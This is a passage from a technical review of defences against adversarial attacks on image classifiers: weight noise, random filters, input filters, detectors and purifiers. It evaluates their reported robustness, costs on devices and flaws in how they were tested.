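At 4/255, averaging turned a gain of 9.7 points into a loss of 6.4. All five variants of PNI fell below the network without noise at both budgets. Three variants on DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, also fell below the network without noise, by 1.1 to 1.7 points with only five draws. PNI had passed the checklist, so passing it cannot rule out gradient masking.

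PNI raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points at the larger budget, but it seems to have made the network less robust while its noise hid the loss. ResNet-50 is not a small network, but the ResNet-20 showed the same pattern when Rakin and colleagues switched off its noise.

### Random Projection Filters: random weights in the first layer

PNI adds noise to weights that training has already chosen. Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, replace some of the weights entirely. At every pass, their method draws Nᵣ of a layer's N filters at random and keeps the others as training left them:

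z = [F₁ ∗ x, …, F_Nᵣ ∗ x, F_Nᵣ₊₁ ∗ x, …, F_N ∗ x], with F₁ to F_Nᵣ drawn from N(0, 1/r²)

The star stands for convolution and r is the width of the filter, so the weights of a 3 × 3 filter have a standard deviation of one third.

A network can still work with random filters because random projections roughly preserve distances. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, with enough random directions, the squared distance between any two points in a set changes by at most a small fraction. Images that were far apart therefore stay far apart, whichever filters the network draws. Dong and Xu extend this result to layers that mix random and trained filters. Their bound requires fewer random filters when the trained weights are small, so they penalise the size of those weights more strongly, which increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.04% to 64.38%.

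On a ResNet-18, 48 of the first layer's 64 filters were made random. Making all 64 random lowered clean accuracy from 83.79% to 73.60%, while making only a tenth of them random lowered accuracy under PGD from 61.27% to 58.26%. The choice of layer also affected accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 63.57% with random filters in the second layer but only 48.06% with them in the fourteenth, about the same as with no random filters.

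### CTRW: random weights with a minimum spread

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, combine learned noise with a limit on how far training can shrink it. Their method, Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), multiplies each value entering a layer by a random weight:

W = μ + σ ⊙ δ, with δ drawn from N(0, 1)

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Training adjusts both the means μ and the standard deviations σ. Without a lower limit, most σ values shrank towards zero, as they did in PNI with ordinary training, and accuracy under PGD was 54.59%. Ma and colleagues therefore keep the sum of the σ values above about 1,000.

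They derive this lower bound from the similarity between gradients. If two draws of W point in nearly unrelated directions, the gradients that pass through them do too, and an attack on one draw should transfer poorly to the next. The lowest cosine similarity they found between two draws was 0.78 without the bound and −0.06 with it. With the bound, about 46% of pairs fell below their threshold. They also estimate an upper bound of about 2,400, above which clean accuracy drops. The best total in their tests was 2,048.

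CTRW's main result is 73.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 25.87 points above the same network without noise. The table compares CTRW with random filters and RSE-style additive noise, all on adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The attack budget is 8/255, except for DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary instead of working within a budget. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM with momentum.

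| Network | Clean | FGSM | MI-FGSM, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.84% | 56.70% | 54.96% | 52.16% | 47.69% | 0.35% |
| Additive noise before convolutions | 81.24% | 59.19% | 57.83% | 57.61% | 62.25% | 73.44% |
| Random Projection Filters | 83.79% | 62.71% | 60.72% | 61.27% | 64.38% | 79.43% |
| CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 65.47% | 69.48% | 73.56% | 82.45% |

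Without noise, accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, from FGSM to AutoAttack. With CTRW, the order is almost reversed. One FGSM step lowers accuracy more than 20 PGD steps do, which is the first warning sign on the checklist, and AutoAttack lowers it less than either.

The test procedure probably explains this. Ma and colleagues do not describe using EOT in the main paper. Their attack draws δ once and uses that draw to compute the gradient at every step. The network then classifies the finished image with a new draw. Dong and Xu also use one set of random filters for the attack and another for the final classification.

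This kind of test measures how well an attack transfers from one draw to another. Stronger attacks fit the first draw more closely, which can make them transfer less well. DeepFool is the clearest case, since it stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary for the current draw. When DeepFool was used against CTRW, a new draw put nearly all of the images back in the correct class.

Ma and colleagues also report that accuracy under PGD stays within one percentage point of 69% from just over 10 steps to 100. All those steps use the same random draw, so this stability doesn't show that the attack has found the most damaging change to the input. The 25.87-point gain applies only to an attacker who doesn't average over random draws. CTRW may keep some of that gain under EOT, but PNI's gain on ResNet-50 became a loss under EOT, so a developer should not rely on CTRW's AutoAttack score.

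### Weight noise during training only

A network that is random only while it trains avoids this problem. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, use weight noise to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. Flat minima often go with better results on new images. Their method starts from TRADES and adds a small Gaussian change u to the weights w:

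L(f_w(x), y) + (1/λ) · average over u of L(f_w₊ᵤ(x), f_w₊ᵤ(x + δ))

The two terms do the same jobs as in TRADES, with 1/λ in place of β, but the second now covers weights throughout a small region around w. Averaging over many values of u would be slow, so they approximate the output with a Taylor expansion:

f_w₊ᵤ(x) ≈ f_w(x) + f′_w(x)ᵀu + ½ uᵀ f″_w(x) u

The derivatives are with respect to the weights. Training compares each of the three terms on the clean image with the same term on the attacked image. Using only the first term gives almost exactly TRADES. The other two terms also push the network to respond to weight changes in the same way on both images.

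The finished network contains no noise, so the standard AutoAttack is a suitable test. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the method raised a MobileNetV2's accuracy from 46.4% to 47.8% under AutoAttack and from 79.73% to 81.86% on clean images. Jin and colleagues also combined it with adversarial weight perturbation, which moves the weights in a harmful direction before each update. The combination scored 49.4%, compared with 47.7% for weight perturbation alone. The best distilled MobileNetV2, trained with CGARD, scored 50.86%, but it needed a robust teacher.

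On a version of ResNet-18, the method scored 50.3% with the chosen weight on the extra terms. Other weights gave 48.4% to 49.7% with no clear trend, so part of the best result may be due to chance. A VGG-16 gained only 0.1 points. These gains are far smaller than CTRW's 25.87 points, but they don't depend on the attacker failing to average over the randomness.

### Randomized Adversarial Training against two norms

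Noise may also help against changes that adversarial training did not cover. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) proposes Randomized Adversarial Training (RAT), which combines adversarial training for ℓ∞ changes with random noise. RAT adds the noise to the image, so the network computes f(x + η) during inference and, unlike in RND-AT, during training too.

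They argue that a successful defence against ℓ∞ attacks is little evidence of robustness to ℓ2 attacks, and vice versa. For CIFAR-10, they chose an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, so the regions of allowed perturbations around each image have equal volume. In two dimensions, such regions could overlap by up to about 98%. In 3,072 dimensions, they calculate that the overlap is at most 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ of the volume.

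Random points in a region are a poor guide to adversarial examples, so they also ran attacks:

| Adversarial training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| With ℓ∞ changes | 43% | 37% |
| With ℓ2 changes | 37% | 52% |

The changes made by the ℓ2 PGD attack all exceeded the ℓ∞ budget, yet the network trained on ℓ∞ changes still classified 37% of images correctly, so protection carries over in part. The true figure may be lower, because a C&W attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%, and Araujo and colleagues report that this attack's changes stayed within the ℓ2 budget. If so, the ℓ2 PGD attack missed many adversarial examples.

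Training on both kinds of change worked against PGD but failed against C&W. Noise at inference helped against C&W but did badly against ℓ∞ PGD. Araujo and colleagues found that RAT gave the best balance. But images from C&W, like those from DeepFool, tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where fresh noise can easily undo the attack. An attacker can counter this by averaging over noise draws or by requiring a larger margin κ.

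Gaussian noise can provide provable guarantees against ℓ2 attacks. In practice, however, noise injection is often less effective than adversarial training, according to *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020).

### What the randomness costs on a device

The amount of computation on a phone or camera depends on how many passes the network makes for each answer and how many random numbers it draws in each pass. The counts below follow from the network designs and assume CIFAR-10 images.

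| Method and network | Passes per answer | Random numbers per answer | Extra stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE, ResNet-20 | 10 | 1.9 million | None |
| PNI on weights, ResNet-20 | 1 | 0.27 million | 20 noise scales |
| PNI on weights, ResNet-18 | 1 | 11.2 million | One noise scale per layer |
| Random Projection Filters, ResNet-18 | 1 | 1,296 | None |
| CTRW at the first layer's input, ResNet-18 | 1 | 3,072 | A mean and a standard deviation for each random weight |
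| Taylor-expansion training, any network | 1 | None | None |

The largest drawback is the computation needed for repeated passes. Liu and colleagues used 50 passes in their main tests but found that about ten were enough for clean accuracy. Ten passes raise a ResNet-20 from 41 million operations per image to 410 million. A MobileNetV2 that takes 75 milliseconds on an old phone would take 750 milliseconds. Random filters in the first layer have the same drawback if a developer combines several answers, because every later layer must run again for each draw.

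Generating Gaussian numbers also takes time, since a device usually has to produce uniform random bits and convert them. If each number took 20 operations, PNI would add about 13% to a ResNet-20's computation, while random filters would add almost nothing to a ResNet-18's. The numbers must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess the generator's seed can compute exact gradients for the next draw.

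Taylor-expansion training instead requires more time and memory from the developer. On a WideResNet-34-10, Jin and colleagues measured 2,362 seconds per epoch, compared with 1,666 for TRADES, and memory use rose from 12.9 to 26.4 gigabytes.

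## Transforming the input without retraining the network

Adding noise inside a network usually requires retraining it. A developer who cannot retrain, perhaps because another company supplied the network, can put a filter in front of it instead. The network classifies the filtered image t(x). The filter has to weaken the attacker's changes to the image but keep the details that identify the object.

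### How the filters work

Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer levels for each colour. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce a value v between 0 and 1 to i bits by rounding:

round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Rounding colour values to 4 bits leaves neighbouring levels 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale. A value of 120 becomes 119. If an attacker raises it to 125, the filter still rounds it to 119, which removes the change. But if the attacker raises it to 128, the filter rounds it to 136, roughly doubling the change from 8 steps to 17. A change of 8 steps moves nearly half of all values across a rounding boundary, so the filter works much better against smaller changes.

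JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the finest patterns most coarsely. Much of an attacker's change is fine detail, which rounds to zero. Lower quality settings round more coarsely and remove more of the picture along with the attack.

Gaussian blur replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If nine neighbouring values each move up or down by 8 steps at random, their unweighted average typically moves by less than 3. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again has a similar effect. Both methods also soften the edges that the network uses to recognise objects.

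A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it, so one extreme pixel has little influence. It works best against attacks that change a few pixels heavily, such as one version of the C&W attack. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this attack reduced the accuracy of a MobileNet, the predecessor of MobileNetV2, to 0%, and a 2 × 2 median filter restored it to 85%. The attacker in these tests did not know about the filter.

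Random resizing and padding changes the position and scale of the image. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged in the same proportion, from 32 to 35 pixels, would have only 29 versions.

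Random resizing and padding is meant to defeat attacks tuned to one exact alignment of pixels. On Inception-v3, which is not a small network, it raised accuracy from 0% to 96.9% under the C&W attack, but only from 33.0% to 52.4% under FGSM with a budget of 10 steps. Xie and colleagues think that iterative attacks fit the original network too closely to survive the transformation. Another likely reason for the difference is that C&W's images lie only just past the class boundary.

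In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested two more elaborate methods. Total variance minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, chosen from a database of one million to match the original closely.

### Clean accuracy and running time

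Each filter also damages ordinary images. The MobileNet figures below come from Xu and colleagues, the EfficientNetB0 figures from Mukta and colleagues, and the Inception-v3 figures from Xie and colleagues. Mukta's and Xie's groups tested only images that their networks already classified correctly, so accuracy without a filter is 100% for those two networks.

| Filter | Network | Clean accuracy without filter | Clean accuracy with filter |
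|---|---|---|---|
| Bit depth, 5 bits | MobileNet | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| Bit depth, 4 bits | MobileNet | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | MobileNet | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | MobileNet | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | EfficientNetB0 | 100% | 91.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | EfficientNetB0 | 100% | 84.2% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | EfficientNetB0 | 100% | 74.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Inception-v3 (not small) | 100% | 97.3% |

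Retraining on filtered images can recover some of this loss, though the main convenience of a filter is that it avoids retraining. Retraining also made the filters tested by Guo and colleagues look much stronger, but the attack images had been made for the original network. Under those conditions, a ResNet-50 trained on quilted images resisted 80% to 90% of attacks. When the attacker used the retrained network, still without knowing about the filter, accuracy under C&W was 30.51% with quilting and 48.41% with total variance minimisation. JPEG and bit-depth reduction gave little protection in that test.

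The simple filters take almost no time. On an ordinary processor in Google Colab, Mukta and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds per image for bit-depth reduction, 0.15 for Gaussian blur and 0.74 for JPEG. MobileNetV2 took 390 milliseconds, so JPEG added about 0.2%. Times on a phone would differ, but the filter would probably still be a small part of the total.

Random resizing and padding adds computation beyond the resizing itself, because the network has to process a larger image. Enlarging the input from 299 × 299 to 331 × 331 increases the number of pixels by 23% and the computation in the convolutional layers by about as much. Quilting is harder to fit on a small device. One million colour patches of 5 × 5 pixels take up 75 megabytes at one byte per value, over five times the storage of MobileNetV2, and the device has to search them for every part of the image.

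A developer can also put a filter in front of an adversarially trained network. Xie and colleagues did this in a 2017 competition and came second among 107 teams with a score of 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. But that network had trained on single-step attacks, so the result does not show how much the filter would improve a network trained with PGD.

### Six filters on three networks

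In September 2026, Mukta and colleagues published a test of six filters on ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. They took 500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, that all three networks classified correctly. They attacked each network with white-box FGSM at ε values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, without accounting for the filters.

At ε = 0.001, FGSM fooled EfficientNetB0 on every image and the other two networks on over 90%. The table shows how often a filter restored the correct class at this ε. The last column gives EfficientNetB0's accuracy on filtered clean images.

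| Filter | ResNet50, recovery | MobileNetV2, recovery | EfficientNetB0, recovery | EfficientNetB0, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit depth, 4 bits | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% | 57.0% |
| Gaussian blur (σ = 1), then JPEG (quality 75) | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% | 78.8% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% | 63.2% |
| Median, 5 × 5 | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% | 55.2% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% | 80.4% |
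| Shrink to half size and enlarge | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% | 73.4% |

No filter restored more than 9% of images for MobileNetV2 at the larger budgets. Mukta and colleagues conclude that filters fail on networks that, like MobileNetV2, use depthwise-separable (two-step) convolutions. They suggest that this design produces adversarial changes that line up more closely with the network's class boundaries, so a filter that only weakens the change leaves enough of it to cause a misclassification. They have not yet tested this explanation.

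The percentages fit recovery rates among the images that FGSM fooled, although Mukta and colleagues define their score as a share of all 500 images. The 52.23% is 246 of the 471 images that fooled ResNet50, and the 25.99% is 118 of the 454 that fooled MobileNetV2. With the 4-bit filter, ResNet50's accuracy on all the attacked images must lie between 49.2% and 55.0%, depending on how it classified the 29 images that FGSM had failed on. For MobileNetV2 with blur and JPEG, the range is 23.6% to 32.8%.

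The same ε also seems to have meant different things for different networks. Mukta and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between each original image and its attacked version, which falls as the change gets larger:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

The PSNR is 26.28 decibels both for ResNet50 at ε = 0.05 and for MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.1, so FGSM appears to have changed ResNet50's images twice as much at the same ε. The larger change should have made recovery harder for ResNet50, so it doesn't explain why ResNet50 did better, but it means the two networks weren't compared on equally altered images.

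An attack with ε = 0.001 is too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit image file. On the study's scale from −1 to 1, it changes each colour value by about an eighth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding to the nearest whole step would remove it. The attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the network, which is impossible through a camera. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by converting their attacked images to 8 bits before testing.

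The published PSNR at this budget is 51.16 decibels for both ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, almost exactly what results when half of all pixel values drop by one whole step. The program may therefore have rounded the attacked values down to whole numbers, which would replace the attacker's change with a different one. Saving the attacked images as ordinary files and classifying them without any filter would be a useful control.

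### The EfficientNetB0 result and the role of architecture

For EfficientNetB0, the PSNR is about 4.56 decibels at every budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal input scaling and leave the figure out of their comparison of image quality. But a PSNR of 4.56 decibels means that the original and attacked values typically differ by about 150 out of 255, roughly as much as a photograph differs from a blank white picture.

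A scaling fault could produce this result. The version of EfficientNetB0 in Keras, the software library used, takes values from 0 to 255 and scales them itself, whereas the paper describes images on a scale from −1 to 1. If the program capped the attacked values at 1 in images that ran up to 255, almost every value would end up the same. FGSM would then appear to succeed at every budget, no filter could restore the picture and the PSNR would barely change, all of which happened. The best recovery was 3 images out of 500, about what guessing among 200 classes would give.

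The bit-depth reduction results also suggest a fault. With 6 bits, EfficientNetB0 classified 89.2% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The levels are then about four steps apart, while the attack should move each value by only an eighth of a step. Most values should therefore round to the same level in both the clean and attacked images, and the network should usually classify both the same way. The 0.6% is weak evidence about EfficientNetB0 until someone repeats the test with verified scaling.

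Without EfficientNetB0, the argument about architecture rests on one network of each kind. ResNet50 has over seven times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, and the two also differ in depth, width and training. Mukta and colleagues reject size as an explanation because EfficientNetB0 is larger than MobileNetV2 but recovered less, but that comparison relies on the doubtful figures. They also varied the strength of the blur and found a clear peak for ResNet50 but none for MobileNetV2. This suggests that adjusting the blur won't fix MobileNetV2's poor recovery, but not that its convolutions are the cause.

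The gap between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 is also less consistent than the best scores suggest. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap for blur followed by JPEG (27.1% to 35.6% and 22.3% to 30.0%) and for JPEG alone. A better test of the architecture would compare two versions of one network, one with ordinary convolutions and one with depthwise-separable convolutions, trained in the same way and similar in size.

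Earlier evidence partly supports the finding for small networks. Xu and colleagues tested such filters in 2017 on MobileNet, a depthwise-separable network, although Mukta and colleagues write that nobody had tested them on networks of this type. Under FGSM, MobileNet's accuracy rose from 1% to 5% with 4-bit colour and to 33% with a 3 × 3 median filter. Recovery from FGSM was therefore also poor in the 2017 test, which used a different implementation and adversarial images that fitted into 8 bits.

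The same experiments contradict the 2026 paper's claim that filters must do worse against any attack stronger than FGSM. Under one C&W attack, reducing images to 4-bit colour raised MobileNet's accuracy from 10% to 84%. C&W is the stronger attack on an undefended network, but if the attacker has not planned for the filter, the filter can undo C&W's small changes more easily than FGSM's full-budget steps. Testers therefore can't assume that FGSM is the easiest attack for a filter to counter.

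Mukta and colleagues also claim to have disproved that image quality can be used as a proxy for robustness. They found no significant correlation between PSNR and recovery, with coefficients of −0.31 for ResNet50 and 0.09 for MobileNetV2. The p-values are consistent with a comparison of 14 filter settings, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a strong correlation. The result is still a good reason to measure recovery directly.

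### Detecting an attack by comparing outputs

A filter that cannot restore the correct class may still help reveal an attack. Xu and colleagues run the network on the original image and again on the filtered one, then add up the differences between the two lists of class probabilities:

δ = ‖p(x) − p(t(x))‖₁

The score δ ranges from 0, when the network's probabilities are the same before and after filtering, to 2, when the network gives one class a probability of 1 before filtering and a different class a probability of 1 afterwards. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before filtering and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, δ is 1.4. The detector rejects an image when δ exceeds a threshold τ, which the developer sets using clean images. With several filters, the detector uses the largest δ.

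For MobileNet, Xu and colleagues combined 5-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area. With a threshold of 1.2128, the detector caught 85.94% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the network, but only 43.4% of those made with FGSM. It also rejected 8.33% of clean images, although they had set the threshold to reject at most 5% on a separate set. At that rate, a camera that classifies 1,000 clean images a day would raise about 83 false alarms daily.

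Mukta and colleagues propose the same rule for depthwise-separable networks. Their evidence is that filters often changed EfficientNetB0's answers on clean images but almost never corrected its answers on attacked ones. Across the 14 filter settings in their table, clean accuracy fell by an average of 23.1 points, although they report 24.1. But if clean outputs change a lot and attacked outputs hardly change, a rule that rejects large changes will reject the clean images and accept the attacked ones. Reversing the rule would not solve the problem, because even the most damaging filter left 55.2% of clean images correctly classified.

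Their figures also do not show how far the attacked outputs moved. An image that goes from one wrong class to another counts as unrecovered, even though δ may be close to 2. To test the proposal, they would need to measure δ on clean and attacked images and report the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold. They leave this test to future work, along with the case of an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep δ below τ. The possible scaling fault in EfficientNetB0 would affect this evidence too.

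The choice of filter has a large effect on detection. Liu, DiValentin and colleagues tested 33 transformations as detectors in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2024). On CIFAR-10, mean and median filters were among the four best against both FGSM and C&W, while colour reduction was among the four worst. Pairs of the best filters detected 95% to 100% of FGSM examples on average. Detection rates alone cannot show whether a detector is useful, because a detector that rejects every image also detects every attack.

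Adding more filters did not always help. When Liu, DiValentin and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 with PGD, 9% of the filter combinations they tried detected no attacks and 32% caught fewer than half. Some of these weak combinations contained five or more transformations, the number recommended for the Barrage of Random Transforms method. Liu and colleagues recommend three strong filters, which also take less time and distort the image less.

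*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion. Xu and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it, but only on handwritten digits.

Detection takes far longer than filtering because the network has to run again on every filtered image. Mukta and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but based on their own timings, detection with one filter would raise MobileNetV2's time from 390 to about 780 milliseconds. The three-filter detector needs four runs per image, which would take 300 milliseconds on the old phone where MobileNetV2 takes 75.

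### Compression by learned codecs

JPEG leaves visible block edges and other artefacts that a classifier may never have seen in training. Learned codecs try to avoid this. An encoder network turns the image into a compact code, and a decoder network reconstructs a picture from it. Little of the attacker's change should survive if the code keeps only what the decoder needs for a convincing picture. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, give the usual training loss as

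L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the number of bits in the code, and distortion measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A codec with a high β generates plausible detail to replace what compression removed. It might discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate new texture that looks just as natural. The new texture can also cover what remains of the attack.

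Räber and colleagues found that realistic codecs were harder to attack than JPEG or less realistic codecs, even when the attacker knew about them. Their classifiers were a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, so they did not test a small network. Computation and memory are further obstacles on a phone. The encoder and decoder both have to run before classification starts, and a codec with 10 million parameters would need 40 megabytes at four bytes each, nearly three times as much as MobileNetV2. The codec could easily take longer than the classifier, so a developer would have to time both together on the device.

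### Purification by generative models

DiffPure and similar purifiers add noise to the image in small steps before a generative model removes it. Each step mixes in a little fresh Gaussian noise v:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · v

Here βₜ sets the amount of noise in step t. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the object in the image. Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) report in *LightPure* that purifiers usually need only 7.5% to 15% of the noise steps in the full diffusion process. If that process has 1,000 steps, the model still has to run 75 to 150 times to clean one image, which takes hundreds of milliseconds on a typical mobile device.

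The steps have to be small because the method relies on the noise removed at each one being roughly Gaussian. This fails with larger steps, because one noisy image could have come from several quite different clean ones. LightPure replaces the long sequence with two noise steps and a single pass through a generator, without retraining the classifier. The generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and a similarity loss keeps the generator's output close to the original picture.

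Khalili and colleagues ran their purifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board with a graphics processor, and found it up to 10 times as fast as diffusion purifiers and twice as fast as earlier single-pass generators. That would cut the time from hundreds of milliseconds to tens. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so if the time grows in proportion, 20 milliseconds would become about one second. That delay might be acceptable for a door camera that checks one visitor at a time, but it would be too long for a drone steering around obstacles.

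## RND-AT and its rivals under the same query attacks

Random Noise Defense (RND) adds Gaussian noise to every image, which takes one line of code and much less computation than running a purifier. A 224 × 224 colour photograph needs 150,528 random numbers. If generating each takes 20 operations, the noise adds about 3 million operations, less than 1% of what EfficientNetB0 needs for one image. Qin and colleagues proposed RND against attackers who can only query the network. They tested it alone and with two kinds of training, and one of these combinations is RND-AT.

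### How noise misleads a query attacker

A query attacker learns from the difference between two answers. With RND, both answers contain fresh noise, so the gradient estimate along a random direction u becomes

g = [(f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)) / μ] · u

Here f is the margin that the attacker wants to push below zero, μ is the size of the attacker's test step and ν is the strength of the defender's noise. The noise patterns v₁ and v₂ are independent Gaussian draws. A random-search attack such as Square looks only at the sign of

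h_ν = f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

and keeps the change if h_ν is negative. The noise can make it keep a change that raised the margin or discard one that lowered it.

Both kinds of attack depend on the ratio ν/μ. Over short distances f is roughly a straight slope, so

h_ν ≈ μ · (∇f · u) + ν · (∇f · (v₁ − v₂))

The first term is the attacker's signal and the second is the defender's noise, with typical sizes of μ‖∇f‖ and √2 · ν‖∇f‖. The steepness of f cancels out, so the noise is √2 · ν/μ times as large as the signal. Averaging M draws of each answer divides this ratio by √M. In this straight-line model, the share of comparisons with the wrong sign is arctan(√2 · ν/(μ√M))/π.

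| ν/μ | Wrong signs, 1 draw | Wrong signs, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% |
| 5 | 46% | 37% |
| 20 | 49% | 46% |

At a ratio of 20, a single comparison is little better than a coin toss. The attacker would need to average about 800 draws to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. A test step 28 times larger would have the same effect without extra queries, as long as f is roughly linear over that distance.

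Qin and colleagues varied ν and μ on two ordinarily trained networks, a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and an Inception-v3 for ImageNet, and found that attacks generally failed more often as ν rose or μ fell. For Square, μ is the patch size, so its ratios are not comparable with those of the other attacks. Square also makes large changes in colour, which may explain why noise hinders it less than it hinders most attacks.

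### What the theorems bound

Qin and colleagues also analysed RND mathematically. For a convex f, they prove that a gradient attack can get within a chosen error of its best result using a number of queries proportional to

1 + ν/μ + ν²/μ²

At a ratio of 20, this factor is 421. Deep networks are not convex, so a second theorem drops that assumption and gives a factor of 1 + ν²/μ². It guarantees only that the attack approaches a flat point of a smoothed version of f, which may not be an adversarial example. For random search, they bound the probability that noise reverses the sign of a comparison:

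P(wrong sign) ≤ 2Lν√d / |h|

L is a limit on the slope of f, d is the number of values in the image, and h is the difference the attacker would see without noise.

These are all upper bounds, so they do not guarantee protection. Under the first theorem, 421 times as many queries are enough for the attacker, but it may need fewer. A guarantee would require a lower bound on the number of queries or on the share of wrong signs. Qin and colleagues treat a higher upper bound as a sign of better protection. Their experiments support this for the attacks they ran, but another attack could need far fewer queries than the bound.

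The random-search bound is also too loose to be useful at high noise. A Gaussian test step μu has length about μ√d, so |h| is at most about Lμ√d. The bound is then at least 2ν/μ, which exceeds 1 once ν is more than half of μ. Every probability is at most 1, so the theorem gives no information in the range where RND should work best.

A further theorem covers attackers who average M draws. Part of its bound remains however large M becomes, and Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging can help the attacker only so much. But with enough draws, the attacker's estimate approaches

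f_ν(x + μu) − f_ν(x)

where f_ν(x) is the average margin at x over all possible noise. Nothing random is left in this difference, so the attacker faces an ordinary fixed function. Any protection that remains must come from the shape of f_ν.

In their paper on small input noise, Byun and colleagues give a different reason why they think averaging fails, which is that f_ν differs from f in a nonlinear network. In one of their examples, f(x) is the squared length of x, and noise of strength ν raises its average by dν². But the increase is the same at every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. The attacker also has little reason to recover f, since the device always adds noise and the attack has to fool the noisy network.

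### Small input noise on ResNet-20

In the main ResNet-20 experiment, Byun and colleagues trained the network normally and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The table shows how often four label-only attacks, which see only the predicted class, succeeded within 10,000 queries, with RSE and PNI for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 | RSE | PNI |
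|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GeoDA | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% |

Noise of 0.01 is between 2 and 3 steps on the 0–255 scale. It lowered clean accuracy only from 91.34% to 90.57%, while PNI's was 85.15%. Label-only attacks make most of their queries near the boundary between two classes, where a slight change to the input can change the predicted label. The noise changed about a quarter of the labels during attacks but only 2.1% on clean images.

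An attacker can respond by sending each query several times and taking the most common label. At 200,000 queries, 20 repeats raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 31.0% to 46.6% of images. At 10,000 queries, five repeats lowered it from 22.7% to 18.2%. Byun and colleagues consider this kind of attack limited because it did worse than the ordinary attack with the same number of queries, but that holds only for the 10,000-query result. Someone who holds the phone can make the extra queries.

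### Training a network to tolerate the noise

Stronger noise hides more of the attacker's signal but also causes more mistakes on clean images. Gaussian augmentation fine-tuning (GF) makes a network less sensitive to noise by further training an already trained network on images with added Gaussian noise. Qin and colleagues did this for 50 epochs in their experiments. GF requires the training images but no adversarial examples, so each update takes far less computation than in adversarial training with PGD. RND-GF applies RND to the fine-tuned network.

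Adversarially trained networks also tolerate Gaussian noise well, so RND-AT needs no further training and can use the same noise strength as RND-GF, ν = 0.05, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary network. A strength of 0.05 typically moves each colour value by about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. RND-AT's clean accuracy was 87.40% on CIFAR-10 and 58.15% on ImageNet, compared with 89.48% and 61.60% for the same networks without noise.

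### Seven attacks on two large networks

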